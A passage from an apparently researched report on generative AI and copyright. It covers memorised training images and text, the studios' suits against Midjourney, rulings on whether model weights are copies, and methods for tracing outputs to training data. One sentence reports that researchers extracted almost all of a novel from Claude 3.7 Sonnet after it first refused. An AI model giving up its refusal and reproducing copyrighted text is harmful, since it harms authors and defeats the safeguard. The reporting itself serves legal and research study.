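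An early method for detecting copying in video gave each frame a list of SSCD numbers, joined the lists and compared the result with a training video. This method can miss a single copied frame. If one frame of a 120-frame clip copies a famous frame exactly and the other 119 have a similarity of only 0.1, the whole clip scores about 0.11. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) makes this objection and adds that the method can't detect a clip that copies a scene but with different motion. The method also searches only training videos, although many video models first train on large collections of still pictures.

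### Film frames from short prompts

All these experiments looked for copies of particular pictures, usually by prompting with captions from the training data. In January 2024, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen described a simpler approach in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They typed short requests into Midjourney and DALL·E 3 and got recognisable film frames and characters. Some requests named the film. In one, according to Mind Matters' *Cyber Plagiarism* (2024), Southen asked for a screenshot from the Joker film and included the actor's name, Joaquin Phoenix, and the year, 2019.

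Other prompts named no film at all. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), which reprints many of the pictures, includes these examples from Midjourney version 6:

| Prompt, without its technical settings | Who appears |
|---|---|
| screencap | Spider-Man, Loki, Elsa |
| popular movie screencap | Iron Man |
| animated toys | *Toy Story* characters |
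| popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin | The Simpsons |
| yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls | Minions |

The last two prompts describe the characters so closely that a human illustrator would probably draw the same ones. The first three are more surprising. "Screencap" mostly appears with pictures from films and television, so it steers the model towards film stills, and the most photographed films presumably dominate what the model learned about them. A model that favours the most typical answer will draw *Toy Story* when asked for animated toys, much as chatbots choose a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

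These examples show that a user can get a protected character without asking for one. We can't calculate from them how often this happens, because they don't include the number of failed attempts.

### Why characters are harder than copied pictures

A photograph such as the one of Ann Graham Lotz is a single picture, which a model either reproduces or doesn't. A model learns Spider-Man from thousands of different pictures, including film stills, comics, toys and fan art, and can draw him in poses and places that none of them shows. The face-generating networks trained on separate sets of photographs learned what the photographs in each set had in common. The pictures of Spider-Man have his costume in common, and that is what the character's owner wants to protect.

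Tests for copied pictures therefore miss copied characters. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got a recognisable one, but it didn't count as memorised because every training picture was more than 0.3 away from it. A new picture of Spider-Man wouldn't count as memorised either, and an SSCD search might also miss it if the pose, background and angle were new.

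Removing repeated pictures doesn't help much to keep a character out of a model either. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 different pictures of Spider-Man and 500 copies of one poster. Removing the extra copies makes the poster harder to extract, but the model can still learn the costume from the other 10,000 pictures. In Verma and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion needed only a few hundred pictures of a celebrity to produce recognisable imitations, and film characters probably don't need many more. The developer would have to find and remove nearly all the pictures of Spider-Man, including those whose captions don't name him.

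### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on June 11, 2025, and called its service "a bottomless pit of plagiarism". The complaint shows Midjourney's pictures beside the studios' own. Its main set of examples includes 31 prompts such as "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" and "Bart Simpson riding a skateboard".

By my count, 29 of the 31 prompts name a character or a title. The exceptions are "Pixar", which produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.*, and "Superhero fight scene", which produced Spider-Man. These examples are therefore strong evidence that Midjourney will draw famous characters on request, but weak evidence that it draws them for people who want something else. A filter that rejected prompts with characters' names would stop the great majority of these examples but not the superhero one. The studios also suggest screening the generated pictures, which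 might catch the superhero one as well.

The complaint also says that the pictures often contain details the prompt didn't mention, such as costumes and accessories. The same thing happened with the memorised novel, where a title was enough to produce a paragraph. A user who types only "Yoda" gets the ears, the robe and the green skin without describing them.

In its August 2025 answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit, Midjourney compares training to the way people learn to draw, by "internalizing patterns and techniques" instead of memorising individual works, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). It claims fair use, blames its users for any infringement, and says that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025)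 reports that Midjourney also says it can't police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to send notices.

Midjourney could be right that it seldom reproduces particular pictures, and the studios could still be right that it copies their characters. A picture of Yoda in a new pose doesn't reproduce any training picture, but it uses Disney's design. Midjourney's account fits the *Avengers: Infinity War* examples less well, since Marcus and Southen found Midjourney pictures that closely match stills from the film.

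Warner Bros. filed its own suit against Midjourney in September 2025, and the court combined the two cases that November. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that had advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

In the Midjourney case, the company asked the studios for all the prompts they had tried, including those that produced nothing they could complain about. These would help show how often the service copies characters. Getting 31 examples from 40 prompts would mean it copies them most of the time, while getting 31 from 4,000 would be much weaker evidence. The court refused the request in June 2026 (Tushnet, 2026, *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*), but in July the company was still asking for all the prompts and outputs (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*).

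The studios have had more success. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure under which Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 and its video model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) says that the copy must also include captions and any stored embeddings. The studios' experts will be able to search for the closest training picture to any Midjourney output, which researchers could do only for models with public training data.

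The court has not yet ruled on fair use. In July 2026 Midjourney asked it to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement (helping others to infringe). Midjourney relies on *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that limited this kind of liability for internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October. Even if the court grants it, the studios' claim that Midjourney itself infringes would remain.

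### How a rare event becomes a common one

The studies and the lawsuits describe different prompts, so both can be right even though they seem to disagree about whether copying is rare. A rough calculation shows how. According to the complaint, Midjourney had nearly 21 million users in September 2024, and its cheapest plan allows about 200 pictures a month. If one user in ten made that many, they would make 420 million pictures a month, or 14 million a day.

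Suppose 1% of prompts name or closely describe a famous character, and half of those produce a recognisable one. Suppose also that all other prompts produce near-copies of training pictures at the lower rate from the Stable Diffusion test, one in 160,000.

| Prompts | Pictures per day | Chance of copying | Copies per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous characters | 140,000 | 1 in 2 | 70,000 |
| Everything else | 13,860,000 | 1 in 160,000 | About 87 |

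The 1% and the one in two are invented. The first row counts recognisable characters, and the second counts near-copies of whole pictures. The second row's rate comes from an old model and from captions chosen because copying was likely, so it is probably too high for ordinary prompts today.

On these numbers, a user who makes 200 pictures a month and never asks for anything famous would get one near-copy about every 67 years. Users as a whole would make 70,000 unlicensed pictures a day of famous characters owned by Disney and others. If only one prompt in a thousand involved a famous character, the total would still be 7,000 a day.

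Midjourney could replace the invented numbers with measured ones by taking a random sample of its users' pictures, having people look for known characters and searching its training data for near-copies. Under the assumptions above, a sample of 10,000 pictures would contain about 50 recognisable characters, enough for a reasonable estimate. It would probably contain no near-copies, so a company that checked only for those could truthfully report that it had found none.

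## Is a trained model a copy of the works it was trained on?

The suits against Midjourney mostly concern the pictures a model produces, but a copyright owner can also object to the model itself. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, the developer copied the novel by making the model, and anyone who duplicates the model copies the novel again, even if nobody ever prompts it for the text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, but say that no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy. In November 2025, a German court and an English court gave opposite answers.

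### What would follow if it were

If a model counts as a copy of the works it contains, developers who publish their weights would have the most to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main models on machines they control, which limits the number of copies. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, and each download would make another copy of whatever books the weights contain. The person downloading the model would also be copying those books. Lemley and Cooper think this follows from a strict reading of the law, but they don't think it makes much sense as policy, because sharing a model doesn't in itself make it more harmful to novelists.

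Copying a small part of a work can infringe its copyright if the part includes enough of the author's own expression, so a model that had memorised two pages from each of a thousand novels might infringe a thousand copyrights.

Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies. *The New York Times* has asked for this in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, for all models and training sets that include its work. Removing only the memorised articles seems milder but is difficult, because nobody knows exactly which weights store which text, and attempts to remove it can damage the rest of the model. Developers also can't easily find the memorised works to license them. Cooper and colleagues needed more than a year of GPU time to test about 0.1% of the Books3 collection.

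A developer whose model contained a copy could still win a copyright case. A court might treat the copy as too trivial to matter, as courts have done when a painting appears briefly in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper think this reasoning could apply to text that users can't realistically get out of the model, though that would extend the existing doctrine. The developer could also argue fair use.

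### When do weights count as a copy?

In an abstract on Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model that has memorised training data is a copy of that data in copyright law's sense. They think this follows from what memorisation is. If a short prompt produces a chapter, the chapter's wording must have come from the weights.

The US Copyright Act defines copies as physical objects in which a work is fixed, using any technology, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. A disk with an e-book on it contains a copy of the book, even though the pattern of charges on the disk looks nothing like a printed page. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter that a model's weights look nothing like text.

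Lemley and Cooper point out that the rest of the definition is a poor guide. Under its literal wording, a work is fixed only when someone embodies it with the author's authority, so an unauthorised copy would not be a copy. Courts have ignored this requirement, which Lemley and Cooper take as a sign that judges will have to rely on the law's purpose as well as its wording.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv and colleagues argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A new picture of Spider-Man, for example, can infringe without reproducing any training picture. To argue that memorisation isn't sufficient, they compare extracting a training picture from a model to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan may contain information about what a person saw, but a recognisable picture appears only after a separate program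 has interpreted it.

Lemley and Cooper reply that in an extraction experiment the model itself generates the words, with no separate program supplying the missing text, and that a properly designed experiment rules out the prompt as their source. This seems right about where the words come from, but it doesn't settle whether words that nobody ever reads should matter in law. On that question, Lemley and Cooper have some sympathy with Haviv and colleagues.

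### Lemley and Cooper's test

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy in a model only if it is straightforward to get the work out. They start from Microsoft Word, which contains everything a person needs to produce all the Harry Potter novels. Nobody would call Word a copy of them, because a user would have to type in the entire text. A file name, by contrast, is enough to retrieve a whole e-book. They place models somewhere between the two, depending on the work:

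| What happens when someone tries to extract the work | Example | Would a court find a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt reliably produces most of it | The first Harry Potter novel in Llama 3.1 70B | Probably |
| It appears only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts | Works that the model has memorised weakly | Probably not |
| Thousands of attempts produce none of it | *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B | No |

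The middle row is the hardest case. Lemley and Cooper picture the model as a tree that branches at each token. If one path in a thousand leads to the real text, they argue, calling that path a stored copy suggests that the other 999 texts are stored too. The model would then contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They prefer to say that the weights hold the ingredients of the work, and that a copy exists only once the model generates it.

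The comparison with Word suggests instead counting how much information someone must add to get the text in each case. Picking out the one success in 1,000 attempts adds about 10 bits. For Cooper and colleagues' control, a novel published after training had ended, even the most likely 50-token passage needs about 53 bits. The passage in the middle row is therefore much closer to the memorised Harry Potter novel, which needs almost no extra bits, than to text the model has never seen. The other 999 texts have no such advantage over chance. Lemley and Cooper partly concede this, saying it is less clear that the one successful attempt isn't a copy.

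The boundary between the rows also depends on the extraction method. If a passage has a one-in-1,000 probability, beam search often returns it every time, because every other continuation is even less likely. The passage can be in the middle row with random sampling and in the top row with beam search. A better extraction method could therefore turn a model into an infringing copy without any change to its weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the model, the work and the state of extraction research.

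They dislike this result and would prefer the law to cover only copies that reach people. They suggest that Congress could delete the word "reproduced" from the definition of fixation, or that courts could treat the text inside a model like the few seconds of video that a streaming service holds in a buffer. Two appeals courts have held that those buffered seconds are not copies. The comparison with weights is imperfect because a buffer empties itself, while weights can last for decades. Deleting "reproduced" might not be enough either, because anyone with the right machine can already read the first Harry Potter novel out of Llama 3.1 70B, so the novel might still count as something people can perceive. A rule that covered only outputs would also let a company publish a file from which anyone could print a novel, and leave the novelist to pursue the people who printed it or to prove that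 the company had helped them.

Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, including the two main ones about books, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

### Munich, London and Delhi

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court held that the lyrics were too long and distinctive to have appeared by chance, so the model must contain them, even though they exist there only as probabilities. European law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception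 doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the model. OpenAI has appealed.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion wasn't one, because its weights don't store any of Getty's pictures. She noted that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights.

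That is true of most images but not all of them. Stable Diffusion reproduced the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, so at least one training picture had a large effect. Getty's case didn't depend on showing that the model could reproduce Getty's own photographs. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed, whether or not the model still contained any pictures. GEMA showed that its model had output particular songs. The two courts therefore heard different evidence about different kinds of model, as Lemley and Cooper point out, and both could be right about the facts in front of them.

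The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs from a few words. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found four kinds of infringement in the case's six compositions: copying them for training in the United States, copying them into the model through memorisation, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work with some loss of detail. The court applied American law to the training, rejected fair use after about 30 pages of discussion, and found that Suno had obtained the songs by bypassing YouTube's download restrictions. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

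Higher courts in Europe may change the answer. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was asking the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability liable for copyright infringement, and there seems to be no judgment yet. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court suggested Google might be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court, and it concerns a chatbot's answers, so it may not help decide whether a model that nobody has prompted is a copy.

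The Delhi High Court has so far sided with OpenAI in a lawsuit brought by the news agency ANI. On July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the case was over. Prasad (2026), in *'OpenAI's Act Of Storing ANI's Works Does Not Amount To Copyright Infringement'*, reports Bansal's view that OpenAI did not infringe by storing ANI's works. Kishor (2026), in *OpenAI can use copyrighted content to train ChatGPT*, reports that he treated training as "fair dealing", an exception in Indian law. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe the ruling as the first Indian decision on training a language model and a narrow escape for OpenAI. ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law allows fair dealing but has no general fair use defence. *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (Business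 Standard, 2026) reports that the court asked OpenAI to reply in September.

### Bartz, Kadrey and the missing extractions

American courts have mostly decided these cases on fair use grounds. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other that training a language model on books was fair use, and neither had to decide whether the model was a copy.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors didn't claim that Claude had given any user a copy of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, and still found the training fair, partly because Anthropic's software kept such copies from reaching the public. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he ruled that fair use did not excuse downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, and Anthropic had stored more than 7 million of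 them.

Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) calls this a new ceiling for what copyright can cost an AI company. Anthropic paid for how it had acquired the books, so the settlement is little guide to what a company might owe for training on them or memorising them. A company that had bought every book and trained an identical model would not have owed the money. The settlement also left the authors free to sue over Claude's outputs.

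In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs' experts tried to extract text from Llama and got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books. He had earlier called it "nonsensical" to claim that the model itself was an infringing derivative work, meaning an adaptation such as a film or a translation. Courts have generally rejected that claim because a derivative work must resemble the original, which a file of numbers does not.

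Cooper and colleagues' results look very different from what the judge saw. They found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The two findings may still be compatible, because their test extracted the book in pieces of only about 37 words. The answer a judge gets may therefore depend on whether they ask for the longest passage that comes out (50 words) or the share of the book that could come out piece by piece (most of it).

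The same results would have helped other plaintiffs far less. The model had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, after whom the case is named. If the answer differs from book to book, a judge can't decide the question once for a large group of authors, so class actions like *Bartz* would become harder. Plaintiffs could respond by choosing famous books and testing them before they sue.

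Later extraction results could let an author in a new case claim that the model is a separate copy, made in training and duplicated with every download. They could also weaken a defence that copies never reach users, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after it had first refused. But Alsup found training fair even assuming near-verbatim memorisation, so proof of memorisation alone might not have changed the outcome in *Bartz*. Lost sales would also be difficult to show, because someone prepared to run thousands of prompts for a novel can get it more easily from a library or a pirate site.

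### Counting the harm from works that copy nothing

Courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the original. The usual harm is substitution, where people read the copy instead of buying the book. Chhabria thought a different harm would often matter more for generative AI. A model trained on novels can flood the market with new ones and reduce human novelists' sales, even if no generated book copies theirs. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented almost no evidence of this. Alsup, by contrast, compared this kind of complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well, since those children may also grow up to compete with authors.

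The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed this theory, known as market dilution, in the third part of its report on AI, released in May 2025. It argued that generators threaten the market for human work by producing so much work of the same kind so quickly. On whether a model is a copy, the Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a physical medium, so anything they contain is also fixed. Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no case for this. The Office said that whether training is lawful would depend on the works, their source, the model's purpose and the controls on its outputs.

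Edward Lee criticises the dilution theory on constitutional grounds in *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Lemley and Cooper agree that it has no basis in existing law. They cite a case in which a company copied Sony's software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on ordinary computers. The appeals court treated the finished program as a legitimate competitor, and Sony's losses did not defeat fair use.

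Suppose a romance novelist's sales fall from 10,000 copies a year to 8,000 after thousands of machine-written romances appear, none of which resembles the novelist's books. Under the dilution theory, the lost sales count against the developer, but under the older view they don't, because copyright never protected the novelist from rival romances.

Causation is also a problem for the theory. If the developer had left this novelist's books out of the training data and kept everyone else's, the model would probably write romances just as well, and the novelist would lose the same 2,000 sales. The face-generating networks likewise depended on their photographs as a group and hardly on any one of them. Dilution makes more sense as a complaint by novelists as a group, but copyright gives rights to the owners of individual works.

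### An appeals court rules, but not on generative AI

The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training is fair use ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The developer, ROSS Intelligence, was a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to write the questions. The trial judge found that the memos had plainly copied 2,243 headnotes.

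On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair. The court gave the most weight to the fact that ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the material for a very similar purpose. ROSS had run advertisements comparing its prices with Westlaw's.

The court noted that ROSS's system was not generative. It answered each question with existing passages from about ten million court opinions, which nobody owns. In one way, this makes the ruling worse for chatbot developers. ROSS lost even though its users never saw a headnote, so a developer can't rely only on keeping the copied expression out of the outputs. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, draws a similar warning from the case.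 But ROSS copied from the product it hoped to replace, whereas few people would cancel an order for a particular novel because they have a chatbot. The ruling also doesn't bind the California courts that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for a different reason. When there are only a few ways to state an idea, the wording "merges" with the idea and nobody can own it. Westlaw's headnotes have to state a court's point of law accurately, in 800 characters where possible, and they generally follow the court's own language. The editors who write them have much less freedom than a novelist, so a ruling that protects headnotes probably has little bearing on novels, whose protection nobody disputes.

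### Does training use a work's expression?

All these cases involve a disagreement about what a developer takes from a book by training on it. Sag has long argued that copyright permits "non-expressive" uses, in which a machine copies a work without conveying its expression to anyone. Courts have found it fair use for Google to scan millions of books so that people could search them, and for plagiarism checkers to store students' essays to compare them. By the same argument, a developer training a language model copies books to learn facts about them, such as which words tend to follow which, and nobody owns those facts.

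Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, replies in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025) that the comparison fails. A search engine uses a book's words to help people find the book, whereas a model encodes the author's choice and order of words, which its developer uses to produce more writing. On this view, the developer wants the book for its expression. The Copyright Office took a similar position, reasoning that models learn how writers select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents.

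Whether a trained model is legally a copy of the works it was trained on depends on where its expressiveness comes from. If its range came mainly from grammar, facts and common plots, its developer would have used only what copyright leaves free. If it came from authors' particular wording, Charlesworth's description would be more accurate. Lemley and Cooper's experiment with *Sandman Slim* suggests how both can be true of one model. Given the book's opening sentences, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a different story, but it named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt hadn't mentioned. It had learned a fact about the novel but very little of its prose, whereas with the first Harry Potter novel it had learned the prose as well.

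Most training text is probably more like *Sandman Slim*, since a model can store only a small fraction of the wording it trains on. That supports Sag's account of what remains in the weights, but it is weaker support for his account of why developers copy the books, because what a model learns could still depend on how well the authors wrote. A model might learn from ten thousand novels how to delay a revelation or write a convincing argument between sisters without keeping a sentence from any of them. Copyright doesn't protect those techniques, and human novelists learn them from one another, but a model could hardly learn them from text such as telephone directories. Sag thinks there is no sharp line between memorising and learning.

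To test how much novelists' wording matters, a developer could train one model on a large collection of novels and an otherwise identical model on plain paraphrases that keep every character and event but none of the original sentences. If readers liked the two models' fiction equally, the wording would have contributed little, and Sag's position would be stronger. If the second model wrote much worse, Charlesworth would have good evidence that developers profit from the expression itself. People, or a model never trained on fiction, would have to write the paraphrases, because an ordinary chatbot could reintroduce other novelists' prose.

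## Can an output be traced to the works behind it?

Training one model on novels and another on paraphrases would show what novelists' wording contributes to a model as a whole, but a novelist who wants credit or a fee needs to know about particular outputs. Asking where a paragraph came from can mean asking which training texts contain the same words, which a computer can look up. It can also mean asking which training texts caused the model to write that paragraph instead of something else. If a thousand web pages quote the same proverb, all of them match an output that contains it, but the model would still have learned the proverb if any one of those pages had been missing.

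### Searching the training data for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes both the weights and the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with all of the model's training data. For one model, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading through the training data for every answer would take far too long, so the institute builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where a given phrase begins are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly checking the middle of the list and discarding the wrong half. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

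OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of text that appears word for word in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one or continues past the end of a sentence.
2. It estimates how unusual each run is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the most unusual runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
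3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each remaining run.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by the words they share with the prompt and the answer, and gives rare words more weight.

The slowest part, the first three steps, takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 458 tokens.

OLMoTrace needs the full training data, so only the developer could run it on a closed model like ChatGPT. It also matches only wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, so for extracts longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

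A match can also lead to the wrong person. When OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Few people would say the fan who wrote it deserves the credit. The developers warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output or citations for it.

### Estimating what caused an output

Researchers usually define a training item's contribution by what would happen without it:

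contribution of item z = loss of the output under a model trained without z − loss of the output under the full model

The loss is higher when the model assigns the output a lower probability. If removing document z from the training data raises the loss, z helped to produce the output. This is called the leave-one-out test. Running it for every OLMo document would mean training the model 3.2 billion more times.

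Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. For a training set of N items, the estimate is:

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/N) × g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

The gradient g(z) has one number per weight, showing how the loss on training item z would change if that weight moved slightly. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss over all the training data rises as the weights move from their trained values. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far each weight would move if z were removed from training. The gradient g(output) shows how the output's loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The formula multiplies each weight's estimated movement by the matching number in g(output) and adds up the results.

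The average of ten numbers can serve as a model with one weight. Suppose the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. If the loss is half the squared distance between the average and each number, the gradient for 14 is −9 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 14 lowers the average by 9/10, to 4.1. The true average without it is 36/9, or 4.

The formula is much harder to apply to neural networks. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley, where any change to the weights would increase the loss. Training rarely gets there, and the loss landscape often isn't bowl-shaped. H is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Practical methods therefore avoid computing it in full. GradSim leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly, while K-FAC approximates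 it one layer at a time.

### Do the estimates agree with retraining?

To check an attribution method, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model each time, and compare the real changes with those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means its predictions were no better than chance.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report that their method, MAGIC, achieved nearly perfect scores when they removed 1% of the data, with 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods scored 0.25 on the classifier and no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC works backwards through every step of training to calculate how a small change in the weight given to each item would have affected the end result. It takes as much computation as three to five training runs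 for every output it explains, so a chatbot company couldn't use it on millions of answers a day. The Gemma test also covered only the fine-tuning data, so it did not measure the influence of the far larger collection from which the model learned English.

Methods that need less computation do badly when many documents say the same thing, which is common in real training data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When one document stated each fact, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, under 10% of its 50 top-ranked documents were the right ones. A related method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Plain keyword search did well throughout, although the invented facts contained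 distinctive names that made them easy to find.

Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual loss, which multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the model gives that token a 99% probability, only 1% of its signal remains. Influence estimates based on this loss should therefore be weak for memorised passages, which are the easiest outputs to trace by matching words. Removing this factor and scoring each document by its ten strongest tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a separate test with real facts, the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on those facts dropped by 40% when TRAK used the new loss and by 8% with the original TRAK.

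Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. The first model got about 660 of these facts right, and the second got only 261 of those wrong. For the other 400 or so, the second model presumably guessed well or learned from related text, so even a perfect influence score couldn't have singled out the sentences that state the fact.

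For the 261 facts that did disappear, at most 26% of any method's ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both names. Many of the rest mentioned only one, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Results for grammar were better but uneven. Up to 86% of the top-ranked sentences had the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself". Some sentences without the right construction were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

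### Tracing pictures

Researchers usually test attribution methods for image generators by removing the training pictures a method ranks as most influential, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse it fits the original output. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues did this for 110 generated pictures in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), using a model trained on about 100,000 pictures.

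| Method for choosing 4,000 pictures to remove | Time per generated picture | Rise in the output's loss after retraining (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 3.5 |
| Similarity, with ready-made image and text features | 0.02 seconds | 8.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' fast method | 0.02 seconds | 9.4 |
| D-TRAK, based on influence functions | 47 seconds | 9.6 |
| AbU+, which makes the model unlearn the output | 2.3 hours | 10.7 |

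The most accurate method takes 2.3 hours to trace a picture that took 21.5 seconds to generate. If the hardware costs $2 an hour, that is about $4.60 for a picture that a service sells for 5 to 10 cents. The fast method avoids this delay and expense by learning to imitate the slow one's rankings. But it learns only the order of the training pictures, not how much each contributed, so a company could use it to decide whom to pay first but not how much. Wang and colleagues also applied it to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model would cost too much, so they could only check that the fast method agreed with the slow one.

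Artists may care more about whole styles than single pictures. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 60 styles, then repeated this 16 times, leaving out a different style each time, to find which of the 16 had contributed most to each of 320 generated pictures. Their method, which makes a finished model unlearn one style at a time, was right for 45.6% of the pictures. Choosing the style whose pictures looked most similar was right for 33.8%, and an earlier method that scores training pictures one by one was right for 4.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

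The best method misidentified the main contributor more than half the time, even with 16 neatly labelled styles. The test also measured only what fine-tuning added. All the models started from the same version of Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on a great deal of art.

### A thousand pictures and one dollar

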